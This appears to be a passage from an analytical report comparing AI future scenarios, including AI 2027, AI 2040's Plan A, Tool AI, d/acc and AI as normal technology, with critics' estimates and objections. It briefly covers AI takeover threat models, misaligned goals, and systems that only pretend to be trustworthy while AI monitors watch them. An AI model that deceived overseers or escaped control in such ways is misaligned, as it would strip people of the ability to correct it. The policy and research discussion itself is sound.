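The grades support the capability trend. They say very little about which ending is more likely, because both endings share the same 2025 and 2026. In the mathematics of evidence, an observation changes the odds between two hypotheses only if one of them made it more likely than the other did:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence | race) / P(evidence | slowdown)

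AI passing a coding test on schedule is equally likely under both endings, so it doesn't change the odds between them. It also doesn't help distinguish them from other fast futures, such as one in which the most capable systems turn out to be aligned from the start. A fast capability trend does count against the view of AI as a "normal technology" that society absorbs slowly.

The story has a weaker record on politics and alignment, where evidence could distinguish the two endings. The August update found that the early-2026 chapter on coding automation was very accurate but that the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was more of a miss. The Chinese government did not appear to have merged its companies' AI projects or made computing power a top priority. The team also gave OpenBrain better security than it thinks OpenAI and Anthropic have, though it got the gap between American and Chinese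 models about right.

The race in America was also closer than in the story, where OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore imagines two American competitors only one month behind the leader. It also departs from the slowdown ending, in which Agent-4 is shut down. With competitors that close, a committee that slowed one company might let another take the lead, and the 6–4 vote would be harder to win.

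The forecast in "AI 2027" is least certain for the period in which its two endings diverge. The paper compares predicting the strategy of a system smarter than humans to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Accurate forecasts of revenue and coding test results don't remove that difficulty.

### A long chain of events

Even if each event in a story is likely, the whole story may be unlikely. If ten events each have an 80% chance, given the earlier ones, the chance that all ten happen is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). For 20 events it is about 1%. AI 2027 has far more than 20, including a stolen model, a leaked memo and a particular vote, so the chance that everything happens as written is practically zero.

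Kokotajlo and colleagues largely accept this. They describe the scenario as one of many possible futures and say they are "not particularly attached" to it. They defend the detail because it made them notice connections they would have missed, and because readers can check concrete predictions later. They argue that the project would have lost much of its value if they had simply asserted that a smarter system would find some way to win. They invited critics to write their own branches from wherever the story first seemed wrong, and planned to offer prizes for the best alternatives.

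This is a good defence of writing the story, but it doesn't show that either ending is likely. Judging that requires separating the events an ending depends on from those that only add detail. For example, China could fail to steal Agent-2 and the race could still end in extinction. The race ending depends on perhaps four things: AI that far exceeds human researchers, goals that differ from the intended ones, people who don't notice or don't act, and a system able to defeat them. If each has an 80% chance given those before it, the chance of all four is 41%, and at 50% each it is about 6%. People who disagree about AI 2027 would do better to argue about those four probabilities than about details like the leaked memo.

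The objection weakens the slowdown ending more. Once the researchers have a dangerous system, they have to catch it, persuade the committee and solve alignment in about three months. Then the two governments have to avoid a war, and the committee has to give up its power for the result to count as a redemption. The team attributes this ending partly to luck and to "virtuous people winning power struggles".

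## AI 2040: a scenario written as a recommendation

The hopeful ending of *AI 2027* depends on a lucky discovery and two changed votes, so it gives a government little to copy. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a story in which deliberate policy leads to a good outcome. It describes, year by year, how the United States and China agree to slow AI down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. "Plan A" is the policy, and *AI 2040* is the story about it. The story fills 90 pages, and more than a dozen supplements cover subjects such as inspections and economics, making it far more detailed than CFG's "Licensed utopia" or GO-Science's Augmented Growth.

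### Part recommendation, part prediction

The AI Futures Project recommends that governments adopt Plan A, and it predicts what would happen if they did. It doesn't expect them to. Five of the authors put the chance between 3% and 15%, according to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of *AI 2040* but isn't a credited co-author, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the American government in the scenario makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves realistically and cheats when it would benefit. This rule nearly reverses GO-Science's policy-off rule. It lets *AI 2040* show what good policy might achieve, but not whether American politics would ever produce it.

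After the first few years, it becomes hard to tell what the scenario recommends from what it predicts. Most countries join a body called the Consortium, which sets mostly wise rules for AI. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether this is a forecast or a hope. It counts in favour of the plan if such a body would tend to decide wisely, but if the writers only assumed this, the plan still lacks a way of getting good decisions. Richard Ngo, who helped improve the drafts, made a similar complaint under the title "Selective Optimism", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Larsen, the lead author, answered by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones.

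### How the deal works

In the story, AI dominates the 2028 American election, and in 2029 the president proposes to China that both countries slow down together. This addresses the race itself, since neither government dares to slow down alone. China accepts because it shares the worries about job losses and rogue AI, and because it thinks it is losing and would be better off with an enforced tie.

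The part of that reasoning about China is weak. *Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, lists many industries in which China leads, from batteries to industrial robots, and doubts that such a confident country would accept such an invasive deal. Raschka's later figures for open-weight models suggest an even smaller American lead. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that if China catches up, the United States will have more reason to want a deal. That's true, but both governments have to want a deal at the same time.

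Neither side trusts the other, so the next step is verification. The owners of large data centres and the companies that supply them declare their purchases and sales, analysts from many countries compare the lists, and each side sends inspectors to the other. By the end of 2029, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. Companies may keep running their existing models, but all new training stops, and devices in the data centres confirm that it has.

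This is more feasible than it sounds because only a handful of factories make advanced AI chips, a single Dutch company makes the machines those factories need, and a large data centre is hard to hide. The first devices would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and verification would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre, according to the *80,000 Hours Podcast* summary of an interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). But the devices have to be ready in time and withstand a government with strong reasons to tamper with them. Alexander thinks the technology would take one or two years to get ready.

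Training resumes in 2030 on condition that companies publish nearly all their AI research. Outsiders can then raise the alarm about dangerous methods, and a company would find it hard to train a model to be secretly loyal to the company's owners. This works only if enough outsiders understand the research, regulators act on their warnings, and the published methods are of little use to someone with a small hidden stock of chips.

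Publication and slower progress together let dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. This avoids the danger of a few executives, or one president, controlling all the most capable AI, but regulators then have to watch dozens of frontier companies as closely as they would have watched five.

The deal also creates a danger, because the world keeps building data centres while it is in force. If it collapsed in 2035, the new race would be much faster than the one the deal had stopped. The plan's safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, each within easy reach of the rival's military. If the deal failed, the Americans and Canadians would move to seize the Chinese centres, and China would destroy them before they could be taken. The reverse would happen in Mongolia.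 Both governments would lose the extra computing power, provided they noticed a violation quickly and were willing to act.

AI reaches the level of the best human experts in every field by 2035, and then the Consortium stops making it more capable. The remaining danger is that people build a superintelligence before they can tell a trustworthy system from one that only pretends to be. During the pause, companies keep the expert-level systems in guarded data centres, have AI from rival companies and countries watch them, and set them to work on alignment. In 2040 regulators are satisfied and loosen the rules. AI systems take over so many institutions that people can no longer switch them off, and development moves on to superintelligence.

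This last step depends on getting honest research from AI systems that may not be honest. Kokotajlo thinks a decade of purely human research probably wouldn't be enough to solve alignment. He finds it plausible that a billion expert-level AI systems, thinking a hundred times faster than people, could solve it in a few years, but only if they are aligned themselves. His overall view is bleaker than his scenario: "No, we are not going to solve these problems in time."

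### The case for publishing everything

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, calls research transparency the "beating heart" of the plan. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she describes what it is like to work without it. She had just spent months preparing a report on whether AI companies could lose control of their systems, and METR had to justify each question in advance by showing how it related to that risk. METR could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people can't read, but it couldn't ask for a full description of how a company trained the model. A friend compared this to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking whether anyone knew of an unlocked door.

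Lawyers and press officers then reviewed the companies' answers. For months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the information. When other researchers could do so too, they raised points the group had missed.

Under Plan A, anyone could see what a company's own researchers see and run the same experiments. The trained models themselves and customers' data would stay confidential. Nobody would need to know in advance which detail mattered. Rules could also be simpler, because researchers at competing companies, who have the expertise and the motive, would notice when somebody broke the spirit of a rule.

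Cotra acknowledges that governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to give away extremely valuable secrets, and that the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects the world will most likely have to settle for a more limited system of outside auditors. Her experience is good evidence that the present arrangement works badly, but it doesn't show that publishing *everything* is necessary. Auditors who could ask open questions and talk freely to colleagues would fix many of the problems she describes.

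### The other plans

*AI 2040* also sketches what happens if the president chooses differently at the turning point in 2029. In Plan B, the United States sabotages China's AI projects and uses the extra lead to work on safety. The president merges the leading American laboratories into one project, and physical attacks replace cyberattacks. By 2031, the choice is between trusting the AI and risking war. In Plan C, the leading company gives up part of its lead to work on safety, roughly as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Plan D is an all-out race, and Plan S is an indefinite halt.

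Eli Lifland, one of the five authors, estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it from early 2029. Hamamoto gives Lifland's figures, along with the range of odds the five authors gave for each plan happening. "Takeoff" is the time between AI that can automate coding and AI that could take over the world.

| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds of happening |
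|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | About 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: regulation at home | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: burn the lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

*AI 2040* is a redemption scenario, but Lifland gives the policy it recommends, Plan A, less than an even chance of a great future and a 28% chance of an AI takeover, even though he is rating his own team's proposal. He is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15% and compares the plan to Russian roulette.

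The table also helps campaigners decide what to ask for first. Suppose they could shift ten percentage points of probability away from Plan D. Shifting them to Plan A would raise the chance of a great future by 0.10 × (0.42 − 0.10) = 3.2 points, while shifting them to C+ would raise it by 0.10 × (0.25 − 0.10) = 1.5 points. Domestic regulation is therefore the better goal if it is more than about twice as easy to achieve as a deal with China. The team seems to have moved towards domestic regulation. It published tentative proposals in August 2026, and Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He adds that Chinese developers largely build on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too.

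Plan S has no estimates in the table. The team is sympathetic to a halt but thinks it would be hard to achieve and wouldn't last. Alexander notes that the START nuclear treaties held for a few decades and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran for barely two years. If a halt collapsed after ten years without progress on alignment, the world would be back where it started. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute instead doubts that Plan A would work as written, because people working on alignment with AI help would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He still thinks Plan A is worth attempting, since it might produce evidence alarming enough to make governments switch to Plan S.

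### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project chose to write a story because it thinks most proposals for AI policy would fail a test it calls "scenario scrutiny", which is to describe in detail a plausible world where the policy succeeds. For example, a couple trying to save their café by opening in the evenings might think "more customers" was a plan. Writing out the first week would show them that they need a licence to sell wine and someone to cook while they sleep.

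The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* lists the weaknesses that writing a policy out as a scenario can expose. Retraining displaced workers stops making sense once the scenario reaches the year in which AI can do the new jobs too. "Beat China to AGI" leaves out what the winner does with a one-year lead. Making AI companies liable for the harm they cause may be a good law, but in *AI 2027* it would do nothing about the committee's decision on Agent-4. The writer should keep asking what happens next, and whether every government and company has already done whatever serves its interests best, so that the scenario doesn't rely on treaties that nobody tries to break.

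Writing Plan A as a scenario exposed a problem in the plan. The team wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI system that could outperform the best human programmers. While writing that scene, the team realised that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist. It added an "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", a crash programme to develop the technology, earlier in the story. It also changed its own current priorities, because the work has to start years before any deal.

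The team says that passing this test is a minimum. A client can reject a builder who submits no blueprints or cost estimates without having to hire every builder who does. Scrutiny also examines a policy in only one possible world, whereas stress-testing tries it in several, so a careful planner would want both.

A detailed story also lets other people find what its writers missed. In 2031, a Chinese company in *AI 2040* finds a way for AI to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators are content, but the Americans want a ban. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping gives in. *Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the plan has no procedure for settling such disputes, even though each country could by then wreck much of the other's economy. It asks whether the idea is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". Kokotajlo replied that his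 team had debated how much structure to propose, would gladly accept a better design, and considers even an unstructured deal an improvement on the present. He may be right, but governments would want to see the missing procedure before signing.

### What happens if the deal collapses

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that the plan prevents an intelligence explosion at first but then builds up the computing power that would make a later one much faster. The deal holds back better algorithms while the stock of chips grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and about another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson uses the team's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase would therefore make it 25 times faster (5²), and a ten-thousandfold increase would make it 625 times faster (5⁴).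 An explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, estimates that each tenfold step shortens the time by a factor of six, with an 80% chance that the factor lies between 3.5 and 8. Even at 3.5, the year shrinks to about a month in 2033 and two or three days in 2040. The rule may well break down over so large a range, but it is clear enough that the time gets shorter. A cheat could also use every algorithm that the Consortium had published and then banned.

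Mutually assured compute destruction is supposed to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that it would. Inspectors might need days to notice a violation, and that could be too long. His greater worry is that nobody would carry out the destruction. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of retaliation. Here, the same fear would stop China from destroying American data centres after the United States had cheated, because China would lose its own. The chip factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, and by then they would make up most of the economy. China would even end up further behind, with about a tenth of America's computing power instead of about half, because each side's stored reserves reflect what it held before the deal. An essay by Algorism likewise argues that the plan's main weakness is conduct rather than technology.

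Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without waiting for human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy before anyone had checked whether it was real.

How much this extra danger matters depends on the risk without a deal. Making an intelligence explosion faster changes little if it is 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, but the plan could make things much worse if the risk is 10%. Lifland's figures imply a 75% chance of takeover in a race, so it is understandable that the team accepts the extra danger, though a government that put the risk at 10% would have good reason to refuse.

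Davidson would start the other way round, by freezing the stock of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. If that went badly, governments could still build more data centres, whereas they would be very reluctant to demolish the ones they had. The drawback is that better algorithms leak to hidden projects and may produce systems whose reasoning people can't read. Larsen agrees that limiting chips would be easier to enforce and would like somebody to write that version as a scenario. Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A overall, so the two disagree less than the fire metaphor suggests.

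### Published research and hidden chips

Governments can't undo algorithmic progress by destroying data centres, because the knowledge remains. Kokotajlo describes the plan's fourth principle as making progress reversible, then adds "or maybe not all of it". The Consortium reduces the problem by relying on more chips for most of the improvement in AI. If the deal failed, China would keep everything it had learned from American companies, and Davidson fears that its industrial strength could then allow it to dominate the world. He doesn't think this danger outweighs the benefit of making an AI takeover less likely. But an American president would be permanently giving up the country's lead in exchange for a treaty that might last five years.

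Publication also helps anyone with hidden chips. Alexander estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of chips, slightly more than the figure in the main text. The team calculates that a secret project with that much computing power would need somewhat more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo argues that such a project couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

That argument is convincing up to 2035, when the open projects stop but a hidden one could continue. The deal begins in 2029 and the handover comes in 2040, so the schedule uses up nearly all of the team's calculated margin. Yet Plan A also allows the pause to continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment. By about 2042, a Consortium that was still waiting would have to worry that a hidden project was going ahead. Larsen says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain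 substantially uncertain, which makes this one of the less secure parts of the plan.

### Would anyone sign it?

Many critics don't believe the plan is politically feasible. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that it treats Canada and Mongolia merely as convenient locations. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands each control something the deal needs and would bargain for exemptions, security guarantees and money. Another critic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, couldn't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres in Canada just because the country was a soft target for the United States.

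A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement suggested that if voters are frightened of AI and dislike the AI companies, a candidate could promise to nationalise those companies, which is simpler to explain than a treaty with China. The scenario has no such branch, although Plan B comes close.

The replies mostly concern what such a plan is for. Kokotajlo told Axios that it's still good to recommend the right thing to an audience that probably won't listen. Mowshowitz recalls that in January 2020 nobody would have believed in lockdowns and trillions of dollars in government payments, and says a plan made then would have been extremely valuable. Alexander calls Plan A a "floor", meaning that when a politician proposes something else, voters can ask where it leads and whether that is at least as good. Rodriguez and Cox report a 5–20% chance of Plan A or something like it happening, and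 according to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his own estimate.

These are fair reasons to have a plan ready, but they don't fill the exercise's biggest gap. AI 2040 exempts the United States from its own test by assuming that the American government behaves well, so it didn't have to show the companies lobbying against the deal and losing.

### Who would want to live there?

In the scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032, and a "citizen's dividend" pays every adult $45,000 that year and about $1 million a year by 2035. Hardly anyone has a job. Hamamoto gives an employment rate of 17% in 2038, while Rodriguez and Cox give 8% a year or two earlier. The team kept revising the text until September, which may explain the difference. People outside the United States receive much less, an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, so a reader in Lagos, for example, might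 not see the outcome as a redemption. "AI 2040" describes the lower payments as a concession to political reality and doesn't claim that they're fair.

Kokotajlo expects daily life in such a world to be "bewildering and scary", and possibly good. Some critics worry more about surveillance. Nearly all AI would run in data centres that governments can inspect, and the plan bans further advanced open-weight models, so few people could run a capable model on their own machines. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, the guarantee that nobody stores users' conversations covers only 100,000 chips' worth of computing, out of a permitted total of about 100 billion. In an economy where people use AI to run businesses and plan election campaigns, that would leave almost everything open to surveillance. The technologist Ramez Naam grants that the plan has anti-authoritarian aims but calls its proposals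 profoundly authoritarian.

Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse under plans B, C and D, where fewer companies and countries have frontier AI and the public can see less of what they do. He also said that Plan A would still work reasonably well without the ban on open-weight models and with far more private computing. If so, the team should probably change the plan, because it is asking for a large sacrifice of privacy that it doesn't consider essential.

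Many of these complaints stem from disagreement about whether superintelligence is coming at all. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the whole scenario so implausible that he hardly knows where to start. Mowshowitz, who expects superintelligence soon, agrees that anyone who doesn't should oppose Plan A, since its drawbacks would then bring no benefit. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure which camp is right. He suggests that the two agree in advance on a set of triggers, such as unemployment above 25% or a super-pandemic, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occur. Both could accept this, because sceptics expect the triggers never to occur and the worried expect that they will. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep to it, because people have already crossed many supposed red lines.

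## AI Pathways: two beneficial futures without a race to superintelligence

In *AI 2040*, a treaty between the United States and China leads to a good outcome, but the scenario still ends with superintelligence. The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, published in August 2025, describes two good futures without a race to superintelligence. In "Tool AI", developers build powerful systems that people direct, and avoid building systems that act on their own. In "d/acc", short for decentralised, democratic, defensive acceleration, many separate groups build technology that protects people, so nobody needs a powerful ruler to keep them safe.

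Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote both scenarios, which run to 2035, after interviewing experts and collecting comments on drafts. Thirteen people contributed to each, including Vitalik Buterin for d/acc and, for Tool AI, Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. Both men were already prominent advocates of the future they were asked about, so the interviews were better suited to developing the two ideas than to testing them.

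### The case for describing good futures

The Foresight Institute accepts that AI risks get attention "for good reasons", but thinks hardly anyone describes futures that are both desirable and realistic. Most discussion follows a few paths that involve AGI, short timelines or centralised control. People had often mentioned Tool AI and d/acc as alternatives without working out what either would look like. The institute wants funders to spot work worth supporting and policymakers to test their proposals against both scenarios, and it asks readers which future they most want to help bring about. Kokotajlo and colleagues, by contrast, say they "emphatically" did not write *AI 2027* in the hope of making it come true.

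The management professor Ethan Mollick shares the complaint. In WBUR's *Are we thinking about AI the wrong way?* (2025), he says people talk too much about catastrophe and too little about making AI work for people, which will leave everyone unprepared. In *AI in 2035*, another hopeful scenario, stdm goes further and quotes the maxim that "we cannot create what we cannot imagine". The maxim is too strong, since few of the people who built the internet pictured what it became. But backcasting does have to start from a desired future, and a set of threats like CIGI's doesn't supply one.

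*AI in 2035* assumes that AGI is very unlikely to arrive soon, so it offers little to readers who disagree. Tool AI is more useful to them, because it is about people who might be able to build AGI but choose something else.

### What Tool AI includes and leaves out

Foresight describes Tool AI as advanced, controllable systems, often narrow in scope, that speed up progress without replacing human judgement. Developers limit how general the systems are and how independently they act. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) draws the boundary using autonomy, generality and intelligence. The danger comes from systems with a high degree of all three. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is extremely good at one task and takes no action in the world, so it is clearly a tool. An "oracle" could cover every subject and still be a tool if it only answered questions. Developers could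 also combine narrow systems into a larger one that people oversee.

Aguirre thinks tools like these could provide almost everything people want from AGI. But medicine shows that good tools are not enough. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026), which argues for AI that collaborates with doctors, describes an experiment with CheXpert, a system that reads X-rays. CheXpert performed better than two-thirds of the radiologists, yet the radiologists' diagnoses became less accurate when they used it. The article presents this as automation overreach, but a human was in charge throughout, as Tool AI requires. If hospitals can't fix how doctors and software work together, the experiment gives them a reason to remove the doctor.

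The scenario also has to deal with lost wages, since tools can displace workers too if one person with good software does the work of five. It includes "capital dividend funds", national and regional funds that own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories and pay the returns to citizens. Petrini and Erkers acknowledge that poverty would remain a problem.

Several measures are meant to keep developers from going further. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements (with Anthony Aguirre)*, Aguirre calls for legal liability, limits on access, guardrails outside the AI system, and international cooperation. *Tools or Agents?* (2025), an episode of the Foresight Institute's Existential Hope Podcast, adds incentives and design choices. Nearly all of these measures need governments to act, and Aguirre doesn't think the world is currently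 heading towards trustworthy tools.

### Would a world of tools last?

An AI agent that works alone saves its owner the wages of the person who would have supervised it. According to RealClearBooks' *A Conflict of AI Visions* (2026), updates to Anthropic's Claude Code at the end of 2025 let it complete complex programming tasks far more reliably and with far less supervision. *Keep the Future Human* concedes that economic incentives drive the largest technology companies to automate human labour.

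Liability can hold agents back for a while. Suppose the accountant who does the café couple's books earns £40 an hour and, with an AI tool, finishes four sets of accounts in that time. Each set costs £10 in wages and perhaps £1 for the AI. An agent working alone costs only the £1, but some of its accounts contain a mistake that costs £1,000 and that the accountant would have caught. If the firm has to pay for those mistakes:

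| | Cost per set of accounts |
|---|---|
| Accountant with a tool | £10 + £1 = £11 |
| Agent, mistakes in 2% of accounts | £1 + 0.02 × £1,000 = £21 |
| Agent, mistakes in 0.5% of accounts | £1 + 0.005 × £1,000 = £6 |

The firm keeps the accountant if the agent's error rate is 2% and replaces her if it is 0.5%. Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, so it favours tools over agents only while agents are unreliable. To keep the accountant after that, legislators would have to penalise autonomy itself, and firms in countries without the penalty would undercut everyone else. Liability is also a weak deterrent to the worst outcomes, because no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

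Aguirre argues that nobody gains from winning the competition, because if the race continues, the winner is AI itself. He concludes that a country makes itself safer by turning away from AGI. This is a good argument for governments that are close to building a system they couldn't control. But it does nothing to discourage an accountancy firm from using a bookkeeping agent, since the firm has no reason to fear losing control to it.

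Supporters of the Tool AI scenario also tend to see it as temporary, while its critics assume it would be permanent. Petrini and Erkers report that nearly every expert they interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, "at least for the near term". When the Foresight Institute announced the project on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader replied that only one of 39 people in his own survey there had voted to ban AI agents, but his question implied a permanent ban. One of the project's authors agreed that people saw Tool AI as a great solution but "mostly interim", a way to keep the option of building AGI later, once society is better prepared.

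So the tools would need to stay ahead for perhaps a decade, and even that looks unlikely if the limit covers every agent. A limit on only the most capable general systems is more realistic, and Foresight's wording allows this: its tools have "limited agency" and developers avoid "too much" general intelligence. Such a world would have many agents for tasks like bookkeeping, but it would still need to stop people from assembling more dangerous ones out of permitted parts, which is how open-source developers create advanced AI in one of the British government's 2023 scenarios. In Özcan and colleagues' Plateau, AI remains a tool because agents don't work well, so nobody has to enforce a limit until the technology improves.

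Even if a tool reliably obeys its owner, the question of who owns it also remains open. Aguirre calls the concentration of power "a real concern" and asks how to reduce it without making AI less safe, which is the problem d/acc starts from.

### Defence without a protector

Buterin coined the term in a late-2023 essay, "My techno-optimism". According to Technological Metamodernism's *d/acc*, he was responding to "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology in general to advance as fast as possible. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) explains why acceleration, defence and decentralisation belong together by removing each in turn.

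Without the emphasis on defence, powerful technology spreads to everyone, including attackers. The world faces a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody offering protection and staying in charge permanently. Without decentralisation, a central authority tries to keep everyone safe, but it can itself be dangerous. Buterin's example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. Without acceleration, people lose the benefits of growth, and whoever secretly keeps developing the technology gets ahead.

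The argument that d/acc prevents both catastrophe and tyranny depends on the idea that people who can't defend themselves have a reason to accept a strong ruler. If defence is cheap and widely available, attacks do less damage and people have less need of a ruler's protection.

In Foresight's version of 2035, communities own solar panels and batteries that can disconnect from the grid as soon as it fails. Local container farms and seed cooperatives supplement large-scale agriculture. Scientists divide their careers among universities, open-source projects, companies and prediction markets, where people bet on results, so they depend less on any one institution.

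The energy systems become feasible mainly for financial reasons. Equipment gets cheaper, and in ordinary times the batteries earn income by storing cheap electricity and helping to stabilise the grid. The most successful projects in the story stay connected to the grid because selling these services pays for their development. This gives d/acc an advantage over Tool AI, where developers have a financial incentive to depart from the scenario.

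Petrini and Erkers acknowledge a tension they call "resilience inequality", in which rich communities can afford several days of backup power while poor ones remain vulnerable. The same forum reader thought batteries were currently far too expensive to store days' worth of electricity, and that farms under artificial light were inefficient and costly. If he is right, the inequality could be one of the most noticeable features of this world.

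### A pandemic in 2042

Buterin's own example is a disease outbreak in 2042. Prediction markets give a 60% chance that a new virus will cause at least 10,000 cases in your city. The day after scientists identify its genetic sequence, a software update lets pocket air testers detect it. Vaccine instructions that any modern medical facility could follow are due within weeks. Sixty per cent of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Many buildings already filter their air. The outbreak disappears within two months, although twenty years earlier the same disease might have been five times worse than Covid.

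An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose the figure would normally be five, and make the generous assumption that the careful 60% neither catch nor spread the virus. The other 40% bring it down to 5 × 0.4 = 2, so the outbreak still grows unless filters and ventilation cut the remaining transmission by more than half. The good outcome therefore depends on equipment that people installed before anyone had heard of the virus, and an air filter, unlike a battery, earns its owner no money before an outbreak.

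### Attackers and defenders

The pandemic example also favours d/acc because each careful person protects the neighbours too, so the outbreak ends without everyone's help. In computer security, one organisation's precautions often don't protect others. A hospital with old software is open to attack however well the hospital across town protects itself, and an automated attacker can try both.

In the appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, a German set of scenarios, both attackers and defenders gain from AI. If progress levels off, AI detects more threats but also makes phishing more convincing. If progress continues, attackers use agents that search for weaknesses and coordinate attacks automatically. In the British government's scenarios, open access to AI likewise causes both harm and benefit.

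Buterin would agree that dispersing every capability is dangerous, so he proposes choosing technologies that are "naturally more effective" for building and protecting than for destroying. An air tester qualifies because it is of little use to somebody who wants to spread a disease, but a general AI model that finds flaws in software does not, because it is equally useful for repairing and exploiting them. The case for dispersing defensive tools is therefore much stronger than for dispersing general AI. Buterin thinks the most powerful models will probably stay closed anyway, but by Raschka's measure a Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind them.

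He also suggests making the owners of computers and other equipment liable if an AI system hijacks that equipment to do catastrophic harm. That would give even careless organisations a reason to improve their security. It would be hardest on those least able to pay for the improvements, such as a small hospital, unless somebody helped them.

### Three years, then three more

The criticism Buterin found most compelling is that d/acc takes too long. Counting from January 2025, AGI might arrive by early 2028 and superintelligence by early 2031. His pandemic story takes place more than a decade later, and even the 2035 of Foresight's scenarios would be too late. So people would have to slow down dangerous technology as well as speed up protective technology.

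Buterin prefers liability as a first step. He distrusts detailed regulation because it usually exempts the military, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and because it quickly goes out of date. For example, a 2024 California bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million.

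If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies all signed a permit every week. The permit would cover every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't shut down only their rivals' chips.

This emergency brake is hard to reconcile with decentralisation. All three bodies have to sign, so any one of them could stop nearly all industrial AI by refusing, and a government that controlled one would have considerable leverage. Buterin's complaint about regulation also applies. If armies obtained chips without the lock, the brake would stop everyone except the armies, which worry him most. The plan would give companies and researchers time to prepare only if the military also accepted it.

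His version of d/acc also eventually leads to superintelligence, as a combination of humans and machines. He wants people to build AI as tools today, then connect it more closely to human minds through virtual reality and brain–computer interfaces. He thinks this could keep humans from becoming powerless, but the combination would have to keep pace with AI systems that aren't limited by the speed of a human brain.

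### From a good state to a route

The café couple's dream of owning their building describes a good state. A route would also cover how they pay for it and what they will do if a coffee chain outbids them. Routes are harder to write because each step has to follow from the last and account for the choices other people keep making.

Foresight explains more about how to reach its futures than the British government's "positive vision", which lists benefits. It gives each scenario a timeline and enabling conditions, and it worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus on questions about milestones that stay open until 2030. People can therefore check well before 2035 whether the world is moving towards either future. But Foresight presents each scenario as plausible "given specific conditions", and bringing those conditions about is harder.

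For Tool AI, that work falls mostly on governments, and the first to act risks losing business to the others. The route lacks an account of how governments come to act together, which takes up most of *AI 2040*. The route to d/acc is easier to begin, because a school can install air filters and a laboratory can publish a vaccine design without a treaty. It becomes doubtful later, when somebody has to pay for protection in poor places and hold back general AI that helps attackers.

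Erkers discusses combining the two pathways in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). The goals fit together well, since d/acc addresses who controls the tools. Enforcement is harder to combine. For example, the personal assistant in Buterin's pandemic story is open-source and runs on its owner's device, so the owner could remove whatever limits keep it a tool.

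## AI as a normal technology: a future without catastrophe or rescue

The Tool AI scenario depends on governments to stop developers from building systems that act on their own. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect that restraint to come mostly from ordinary obstacles. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades. In their future, AI makes people richer but also brings inequality, surveillance and job losses in some occupations. There is neither an AI takeover nor a world without work or want, so the outcome is mixed.

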